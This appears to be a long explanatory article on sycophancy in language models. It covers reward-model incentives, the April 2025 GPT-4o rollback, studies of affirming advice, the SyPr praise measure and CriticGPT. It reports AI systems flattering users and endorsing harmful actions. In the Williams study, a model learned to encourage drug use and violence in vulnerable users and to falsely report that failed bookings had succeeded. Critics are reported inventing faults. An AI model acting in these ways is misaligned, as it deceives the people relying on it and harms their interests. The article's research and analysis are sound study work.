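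The model generated 128 answers to each prompt. For 64 of them it was instructed to support the user's position, and for the other 64 to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models scored correction higher on average.

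The share of prompts with a positive gap doesn't determine whether sycophancy rises or falls overall, because it counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 2. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.5, the rest have a gap of −0.2, and the base policy agrees with 30% of mistakes in both groups. At pressure 4, agreement rises to 76% in the first group and falls to 16% in the second. The average rises from 30% to 37%, even though the policy has improved on most prompts.

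Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a different model, this time with no instruction to agree or correct. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as predicted.

The setup partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But best-of-N depends on the top scores, which a gap in average scores does not necessarily predict. The gap was also measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write, so it might not have held for answers that the second model wrote without such instructions.

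In a separate comparison, the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This comparison pooled all the prompts, most of which had a negative gap, so it doesn't show that positive gaps caused the rise.

The 30–40% figure may also reflect things other than a preference for agreement. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in length or enthusiasm, and the researchers did not control for either. This concern is more serious because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for length also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. Some of the prompts also contained no mistake. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example is a question about the model's favourite colour.

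The three reward models are small by current standards, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and found that sycophancy persists.

### From the ideal case to real training

The theorems describe an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited labels and can give any answer any score, and the policy reaches the exact optimum for its level of pressure. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops short of the optimum. Errors in the scores can also give high scores to answers that no rater would like, and strong pressure then favours those answers. The paper derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect of the gap, but only in the ideal case.

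The effect measured in real models is smaller and less regular than in the worked example. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The table gives the scores in percent before and after the preference stage. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
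|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases (by an average of 4.2 points), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers. The largest increase for OLMo 3 on opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used automatic checkers instead of preference labels.

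These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They are consistent with the theorems, which allow sycophancy to rise or fall, and a model that already agrees with 92% of opinions has little room to increase. The other two tests left more room for an increase, so the gaps there were probably small, mixed in sign or negative. Yang and colleagues did find a slight lean toward sycophancy in the preference data. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

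Sycophancy can also spread from training on unrelated examples, because a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. The theorems leave this out, since they treat each prompt separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this effect in OLMo 3 and traces the model's sycophantic agreement to the preference stage. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as in the original training. Six methods that also learned from the rejected answers raised it at least as much as the original training did.

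The researchers conclude that the model had learned from a difference between the two sets of answers, even though the preferred ones were not openly sycophantic. Sycophancy learned this way is hard to remove by cleaning the data. The researchers used a probe of the model's internal activity to find the examples most responsible, but removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect on sycophancy. The same method worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

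## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Judgements about answers can come from users as well as paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

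OpenAI explained the incident in two posts. In a short one that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the update.

### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning. They measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal's weight affects what the model learns. Besides the new signal from users' ratings, the April update included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries information over from earlier conversations.

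Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The blogger's two drafts show how this might happen. Suppose the combined signals at first score the correction 0.5 points above the flattering draft. If the base policy flatters 30% of the time and the optimisation pressure is 4, the trained model flatters about 5% of the time. Suppose each of three changes then cuts the correction's lead by 0.2 points. Any one change alone leaves a lead of 0.3, and the model flatters 11% of the time. All three together put the flattering draft 0.1 points ahead, and the rate rises to 39%.

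Adding a new signal can also weaken an old one, even if the old one's weight stays the same. For example, GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation. Adding a second, unrelated signal that varies as much as the first multiplies the standard deviation of the total by $\sqrt{2}$, so the first signal has about 29% less effect on training. OpenAI has not said whether anything like this happened.

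OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory may worsen sycophancy by giving the model more information about what a user believes and hopes to hear.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Neither post gives the weights, a measurement of how sycophantic the model became, or the result of retraining it without the new signal, so outsiders can't check how much users' ratings contributed. It's also somewhat unclear what was new. According to the shorter post, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, while the longer one describes an additional signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

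### Why the tests passed

Before a release, OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The April update generally did well on these tests, but none of the tests used in release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

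OpenAI also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But the test was a weak check, because the model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings and the test measured much the same thing. It could show that users approved of the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them.

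Expert testers, who chat with each new model to see how it behaves, gave the only warning. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

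OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Why people rate affirmation highly

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer soon after reading it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied which answers people favour in such judgements when they ask for personal advice, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

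The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with top-rated Reddit comments and professional columnists' answers. Their main result was that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase of 49 per cent or a difference of 49 percentage points.

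The 49 per cent figure means percentage points. People endorsed 39% of actions, so a relative increase of 49 per cent would give only 58%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, list rates between 77% and 94% for the models, with an average of 87%. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models endorsed actions more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder also gives the gaps in points, from 38 for the lowest model to 55 for the highest. The *Science* paper uses 48 for this set of questions and 49 in its summary, without explaining the difference in the main text.

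These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. Between 57% and 86% of each model's replies did neither, often because the model answered the question without judging what the user had done. The researchers left these out because annotators often disagreed about whether such replies implied approval. Across all replies, the models endorsed about 25% of actions on average and people endorsed 12%. That is still about twice as often, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. People and models differed more in how often they clearly objected, which people did in 19% of their replies and the models in only about 3%.

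The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. GPT-4o defended someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Random guessing would produce nearly the same figure, so the 51% alone does not show whether the models were lenient or had poor judgement. When given 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 22% to 71%.

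Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

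The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
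| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Among those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the affirming one.

A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced both groups equally. Participants also had trouble recognising sycophancy. According to Stanford (2026), they rated the affirming and disapproving models as equally objective, perhaps because models seldom say outright that the user is right. For example, when a user admitted pretending to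 be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, one model replied in measured language that the behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences may come partly from the disapproving replies. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and some participants who felt more in the right may have had good reason to. All the outcomes except the messages were ratings and intentions that participants reported straight afterwards.

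Even the smallest effect on quality ratings could matter in training. The uncertainty range around the 0.46-point difference implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen affirming conversation would then get a higher rating than a disapproving one about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. A reward model that learned this preference would have a reward gap of about 0.36. At a pressure of 4, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 65%. These estimates are rough because different people rated the two kinds of conversation.

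### Training on users' ratings

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on simulated user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with a small Llama 3 model that behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then used KTO, a method that learns from single ratings, to train the model on the best and worst conversations, and repeated the process several times.

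Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for taking drugs or committing violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error.

In another version of the experiment, only 2% of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while responding appropriately to everyone else. It scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. Such a problem would also be hard to detect in an A/B test, because behaviour that affects 2% of users barely changes an average.

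Two attempts to correct the training had limited success. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

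Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what kind of reply to reward, so the results cannot show how many real people would give such ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can react to a reply with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these "Love Reactions" and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

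Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers treated every other reply as a negative example, so a lack of feedback counted as negative feedback, as it did when TAMER recorded unrewarded actions as zeros. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users were bonding with the chatbot, often at a warm goodbye. Because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, the reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals.

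Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. They then compared the resulting models in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight for hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

At a base rate of one heart per thousand replies, the larger increase adds roughly one heart for every 3,600 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the results, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, although the paper's introduction states that the gains came while maintaining both. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and with too much pressure it ended conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

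The weights for helpfulness and safety had not changed, so scores on both probably fell because the model was also trained toward another goal. OpenAI described this kind of weakening. Meta's experiment did not measure sycophancy, but it included a baseline model trained in the same way without the hearts, a comparison missing from OpenAI's posts.

### Ratings given after the consequences

One way to make ratings more informative is to collect them after users know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses.

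Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. A chatbot falsely claims that one of them is, so the customer buys it and leaves pleased. If the customer rates the service immediately, that chatbot may score higher than one that told the truth and sold nothing.

Liang and colleagues scored each outcome independently of the customer's rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when an £800 set would have met the requirement scored 0.8.

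When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the value of the outcomes fell, eventually below zero in the shopping task. When raters learned something about the outcome before rating, such as whether the television was really 8K, both satisfaction and value rose. The raters in these experiments were language models. In a separate study with people, training with hindsight also gave participants better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

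Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some could be harmful, so the method simulates them. The simulation does not use the chatbot's claims about the products, so a false claim that persuades the customer to buy a television won't make the television perform better in the simulation. Even an imperfect simulation therefore removes much of the incentive to exaggerate.

The method is harder to apply to the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. We can check a product description to see whether a television is 8K, but we can be much less certain whether an apology would have saved a friendship, and the result may take months to appear.

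OpenAI plans to emphasise long-term satisfaction, but neither post explains how the company would measure it. One obvious measure is whether users come back, which would also reward sycophancy if people return because they enjoy affirmation. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the affirming model. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to remain active a week or two later.

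### After the rollback

Restoring the previous version undid the April update, but earlier versions of GPT-4o were already far more approving than people. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes results for both models, and the table's rows for all replies are calculated from the preprint's counts.

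| Measure | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: actions endorsed, among replies that took a clear side | 91% | 91% |
| Advice: actions endorsed, among all replies | 19% | 39% |
| Harmful actions endorsed, among replies that took a clear side | 67% | 57% |
| Harmful actions endorsed, among all replies | 15% | 4% |

GPT-5 clearly endorsed harmful actions much less often than GPT-4o, mainly because it took a clear side in only 8% of its replies to those statements. When users asked for ordinary advice, it took a side more often than GPT-4o and still nearly always sided with the user. The figures for all replies are less certain because they depend on how the judging model distinguished open from implied approval.

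The researchers also gave both models the conversations from the experiment on real conflicts and had them write the next reply. Both endorsed the participants' actions about as often, or nearly as often, as the version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. These tests ended in August 2025, so they don't cover later models. When the *Science* paper came out in March 2026, none of the companies whose models it covered commented on it directly, according to Fortune (2026).

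## Measuring praise that exceeds what the work deserves

Cheng and colleagues counted how often models endorsed users' actions, but a model can also flatter someone without endorsing anything. It might tell the finance blogger that the paragraph shows a rare gift for explanation, then correct the sum. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of this kind of flattery. Most tests of sycophancy miss it because they check for agreement or comfort.

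They define praise as a positive evaluation of a person's attributes, performance or products. Praise differs from agreement, since a model can accept a user's answer without complimenting it, or compliment an answer it rejects. Comforting someone ("I understand why you feel that way") or encouraging them ("keep trying") isn't praise either, because neither evaluates the person or their work.

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it. "Great job working through the problem" is a fair response to a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, because the sum was hard for the child. An engineer who gets the same praise for the same sum is being credited for something that took no effort, and may find it patronising.

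### The psychology behind the measure

The measure draws on Henderlong and Lepper's (2002) research review, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, which concluded that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Much depends on whether the child finds the praise sincere and on what expectations it conveys. Vennemeyer and colleagues turned sincerity into a question about the quality of the work and expectations into a question about the person's ability.

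Effusive or sweeping praise can seem insincere because it is easy to contradict. A child called an angel may remember stealing cookies that morning. Praise can also reveal low expectations. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, two adults both solved a task correctly, but their "teachers" praised only one of them. The praised adult typically concluded that an earlier test had shown their ability to be low. In made-up classroom scenes, older children and adults also took praise as a sign of a pupil's low ability, whereas younger children thought the praised pupil was more able. Henderlong and Lepper doubted that this happens much in real classrooms, where two pupils rarely perform identically and get different comments with nobody else present.

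They also called their discussion of sincerity largely speculative and found very little research that tested expectations directly, so the measure rests on two of the less-studied parts of their review. Later work gives the measure some support. Corpus and Good (2020), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, cite research in which children with low self-esteem tended to avoid challenges after inflated praise, such as hearing that a drawing was "incredibly beautiful".

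Vennemeyer and colleagues also separate praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") and the outcome ("that's a strong argument"). *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) provides the best-known evidence that such differences matter. In the first of its six studies, 128 fifth graders solved a set of visual puzzles, and the experimenter told them all that they had done very well. The experimenter also told some that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard, and added nothing for the rest. All the children then tried a harder set and heard that they had done a lot worse. Across the studies, children praised for intelligence went on to enjoy the puzzles less, persist less and perform worse than those praised for effort.

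Henderlong and Lepper pointed out that every child had received some praise at the start, so the comparison could not show whether praising intelligence is worse than giving no praise. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. Li and Bates closely repeated the experiment with Chinese schoolchildren in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019). They found a difference on one test after failure (p = 0.049) but not on eight other measures. With nine independent tests, at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance 37% of the time. The working-paper version, *Does growth mindset improve children's IQ, educational attainment or response to setbacks?*, reports that praise for intelligence had no significant effect on cognitive performance. According to Corpus and Good, adolescents may also hear praise for effort as a consolation prize.

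This dispute has little effect on the measure. When Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted their formula to human judgements, all three kinds of praise had the same allowance and differed only in how heavily any excess counted.

### Calculating the excess

The measure, called SyPr, starts with the praise in a response. A language model finds each sentence that praises the user, labels it as praise of the person, process or outcome, and rates its intensity between 0 and 1. The ratings for each kind add up to the observed praise $P$. The amount that the situation warrants is

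$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ is the score expected of someone like this user, both between 0 and 1. The logistic function $\sigma$ makes the warranted amount $W$ rise with the gap between $V$ and $E$, but never above the ceiling $\alpha$. The excess is $P - W$, or zero if $P$ is smaller than $W$. SyPr multiplies the excess for each kind of praise by a weight and adds up the results.

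In an example with invented parameters, the scale $\alpha$ is 1, the intercept $\beta_0$ is −1 and the slope $\beta_1$ is 3. A child with an expected ability of 0.2 and an engineer with an expected ability of 0.95 both give a correct answer, which has quality 1, and both receive praise of 0.7.

$$\text{child: } W = \sigma(-1 + 3 \times 0.8) = 0.80 \qquad \text{engineer: } W = \sigma(-1 + 3 \times 0.05) = 0.30$$

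The child's praise does not exceed the warranted amount, but the engineer's does, by 0.40. If the child had answered wrongly, the warranted amount would have been 0.17 and the excess 0.53.

The fitted parameters allow more praise, with a scale of 3.22, an intercept of −1.34 and a slope of 4.23. The engineer's correct answer then warrants 0.79, so praise of 0.7 is acceptable, but two such sentences about the answer total 1.4 and exceed the limit by 0.61. Each kind of praise has its own limit, so a reply can avoid any excess by spreading its compliments. For example, a reply that gives 0.7 each to the engineer's talent, careful reasoning and answer has zero excess, despite a total of 2.1.

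The fitted formula also depends only on the gap between quality and expectation. A professor who is expected to score 0.97 and does so warrants praise of 0.67. A novice who is expected to score 0 and gets everything wrong warrants the same amount. Calling the work excellent would be accurate for the professor but misleading for the novice.

### Comparison with human judgements

To fit and test the formula, two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warranted or excessive. They set some aside for testing. The table shows how well several methods identified excessive praise. Each number is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response with excessive praise than to a randomly chosen one with warranted praise, so guessing would give 0.5.

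| Method | Researchers' judgements | Teachers' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a general judge | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Social sycophancy scores | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Amount of praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The general judge saw the whole conversation and rated it from 1 to 5 using a written description of sycophantic praise. The comparison on the researchers' judgements favours SyPr because they had fitted it to other judgements of their own. The second column is a fairer test because it uses the judgements of two American schoolteachers, who had each taught for more than 30 years and received a definition of praise but no training in the method. SyPr did less well on their judgements but still did better than the other methods.

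People differ about what counts as excessive praise. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.742 and the two teachers' was 0.581. Agreement between teachers and researchers averaged 0.454. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that no threshold is universally correct, and designed the parameters so that others could refit them to different norms.

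Just adding up the praise already works fairly well. When the researchers fitted SyPr to one model's responses and tested it on the other's, accounting for quality and ability raised the result from 0.947 to 0.961 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.785 to 0.815 for Claude. Both gains are smaller than the one in the main test, where the result rose from 0.851 to 0.919.

### How often models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues then tested four models on 13,200 cases each. Invented users, ranging from five-year-olds to professors, gave answers to school mathematics, chemistry, economics and moral problems. Other users presented statements that sound profound but mean little. In half the cases the user also asked, "What do you think?"

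| Model | Any praise | Excessive praise | Excessive, no question | Excessive, opinion requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The first column is high partly because the researchers count "that's correct" as the weakest form of praise. Henderlong and Lepper had excluded such remarks, which they considered simple acknowledgement.

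One of the figures for GPT-5.4 seems to be wrong. The last two columns cover equal halves of the test, so their average should match the overall rate of excessive praise. It does for the other three models, but for GPT-5.4 the average is about 11% and the overall rate is listed as 15.1%. If 11% is right, GPT-5.4 overpraised slightly less often than Claude. The order is also unclear from the human judgements, at 17.0% for GPT-5.4 and 18.6% for Claude, because the difference is well within the margin of error.

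Asking for an opinion raised the rate of excessive praise for every model, even Claude, which praised slightly less often when asked. Models may respond to the question as if the user wanted reassurance. But the question also invites some evaluation, and the formula allows the same amount of praise whether or not the user asks for an opinion. Some of the increase may therefore be praise that people would find natural in reply.

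The subject made a larger difference. By SyPr, Claude overpraised in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of responses and DeepSeek in 67.7%. In one case, a therapist justified a moral choice by saying that being there seemed better than walking away, and Claude called this "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". The models generally overpraised what users wrote more than they overpraised the users themselves, most often by calling ordinary remarks insightful.

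The researchers' own judgements show a less extreme contrast for Claude.

| Subject | GPT-5.4, judged excessive | Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Profound-sounding statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's rate on moral reasoning was about five times its rate on chemistry in these judgements, and about 140 times by SyPr. The two sets of figures cover different numbers of responses, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap on moral reasoning.

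The scales for quality and ability may partly explain this. A correct chemistry answer automatically has quality 1, while a moral argument is scored against a detailed rubric. GPT-5.4 estimated that adults would score between about 0.6 and 0.9 on the moral problems. An argument with quality 0.5 from someone expected to score 0.72 warrants praise of 0.30, less than half of what the engineer's routine sum warrants. The same praise would therefore count as excessive more often in moral reasoning.

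The researchers checked the ability estimates for mathematics, chemistry and economics against invented users whose earlier answers had been right a known share of the time. They had no such users for moral reasoning or profound-sounding statements, so nobody has checked those estimates in this way. For profound-sounding statements, the researchers put a five-year-old's expected score at 0.10, while GPT-5.4's estimate was 0.55.

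### Social sycophancy

An earlier measure, *ELEPHANT* (2025), covers subtler ways of pleasing people. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image people want to maintain in front of others. *ELEPHANT* defines social sycophancy as protecting users' face too much, either by affirming their picture of themselves or by avoiding correction and unwelcome advice. Its first version tested eight models for five such behaviours on two sets of requests for advice. The models used indirect language in 87% of replies and protected users' face far more often than people did.

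*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four behaviours in its current version: validating the user's perspective, softening guidance, accepting the user's description of a situation without question, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's description could identify excessive praise. Validation scored 0.481 and acceptance 0.487, no better than guessing, while indirectness scored 0.732. Indirectness may have scored higher because models both hedge and overpraise more on moral questions, not because hedging is a form of praise. The low score for validation supports the distinction between comforting people and praising them.

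Another objection to *ELEPHANT* is that it penalises ordinary warmth. Its validation score rises when a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, even if the reply then gives sound advice. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, therefore rates sycophancy separately from whether validation is calibrated. *FIGS* also had a model write cold replies meant to score as low as possible on *ELEPHANT*'s measures of validation, indirectness and framing. These replies passed *ELEPHANT* and the *FIGS* rating for sycophancy, but most failed the *FIGS* rating for calibrated validation.

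### Praise that is too scant

SyPr has no equivalent of that second rating. It doesn't measure criticism, so it can't detect over-critical models. A model that called excellent work worthless would get a perfect score of zero, as would one that never praised anyone. If developers used the score as negative feedback in training, a model could improve it by withholding praise that users had earned.

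Too little praise may also do harm. Corpus and Good cite a study in which depression and lower achievement followed when children thought their parents' praise either understated or overstated their performance.

Counting shortfalls below the warranted amount $W$ would not solve the problem. The annotators recorded only whether praise was excessive, so the fit was not penalized for setting $W$ far above the praise in an acceptable response. $W$ is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate of the right amount. In the tenth of cases where GPT-5.4's users had earned the most praise, $W$ averaged 8.12 across the three kinds, while the model gave 1.87. Vennemeyer and colleagues see this as evidence that models adjust their praise too little to the situation. Praise did rise much more slowly than $W$, but the annotators did not judge whether these users deserved four times as much praise as they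 got.

A two-sided measure would also need a lower limit, fitted to judgements that include "too little praise" as an option. This limit should often be zero, since someone who only wants to know whether 72 is the right answer doesn't need a compliment. It should be higher when a user asks for an opinion of good work. Suppose the right amount of praise for a strong essay is between 0.3 and 0.9. A reply with 0.1 falls short by 0.2, and one with 1.2 exceeds the range by 0.3. The measure should report the two errors separately, because they could cancel out in an average.

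It would also have to compare criticism with the work's actual faults, because a reply can praise an essay by the right amount and still invent five mistakes in it. One quality score for the whole contribution is not enough for this. For example, the blogger's paragraph is clearly written but gets the interest calculation wrong, and a single score cannot distinguish a reply that praises the prose from one that praises the arithmetic.

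## Critics that report too many faults

Critics are models that point out mistakes in answers, and researchers have seen unjustified fault-finding mainly in these models. The best known is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024. ChatGPT's mistakes had become so subtle that the people rating its answers often missed them. A critic could help those raters, but if it invented mistakes, they might mark down good answers, and those low ratings would become negative feedback in training.

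### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, reads a question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. The usual training would ask people which of two critiques is better, but people who overlook a bug can't easily tell which critique has found it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, avoided this problem by having contractors insert the bugs themselves.

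Each contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. In one example, the original code made a list of *n* separate empty lists. The altered code repeated a single list *n* times, so adding an item at one position would add it at every position. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code, and if it found the bug too easily, they made the bug harder to find.

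The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained an invented or trivial problem, and also scored its overall quality. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, perhaps because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

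### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally and a rater had already caught. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60.4% of the time. The paper describes this last result as assisted people outperforming unassisted people, but the figure measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique.

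Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs to critiques written by people more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT also reported many more invented and trivial problems than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT reported fewer than either model alone. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates without giving the numbers, but they call CriticGPT's rate "still quite high".

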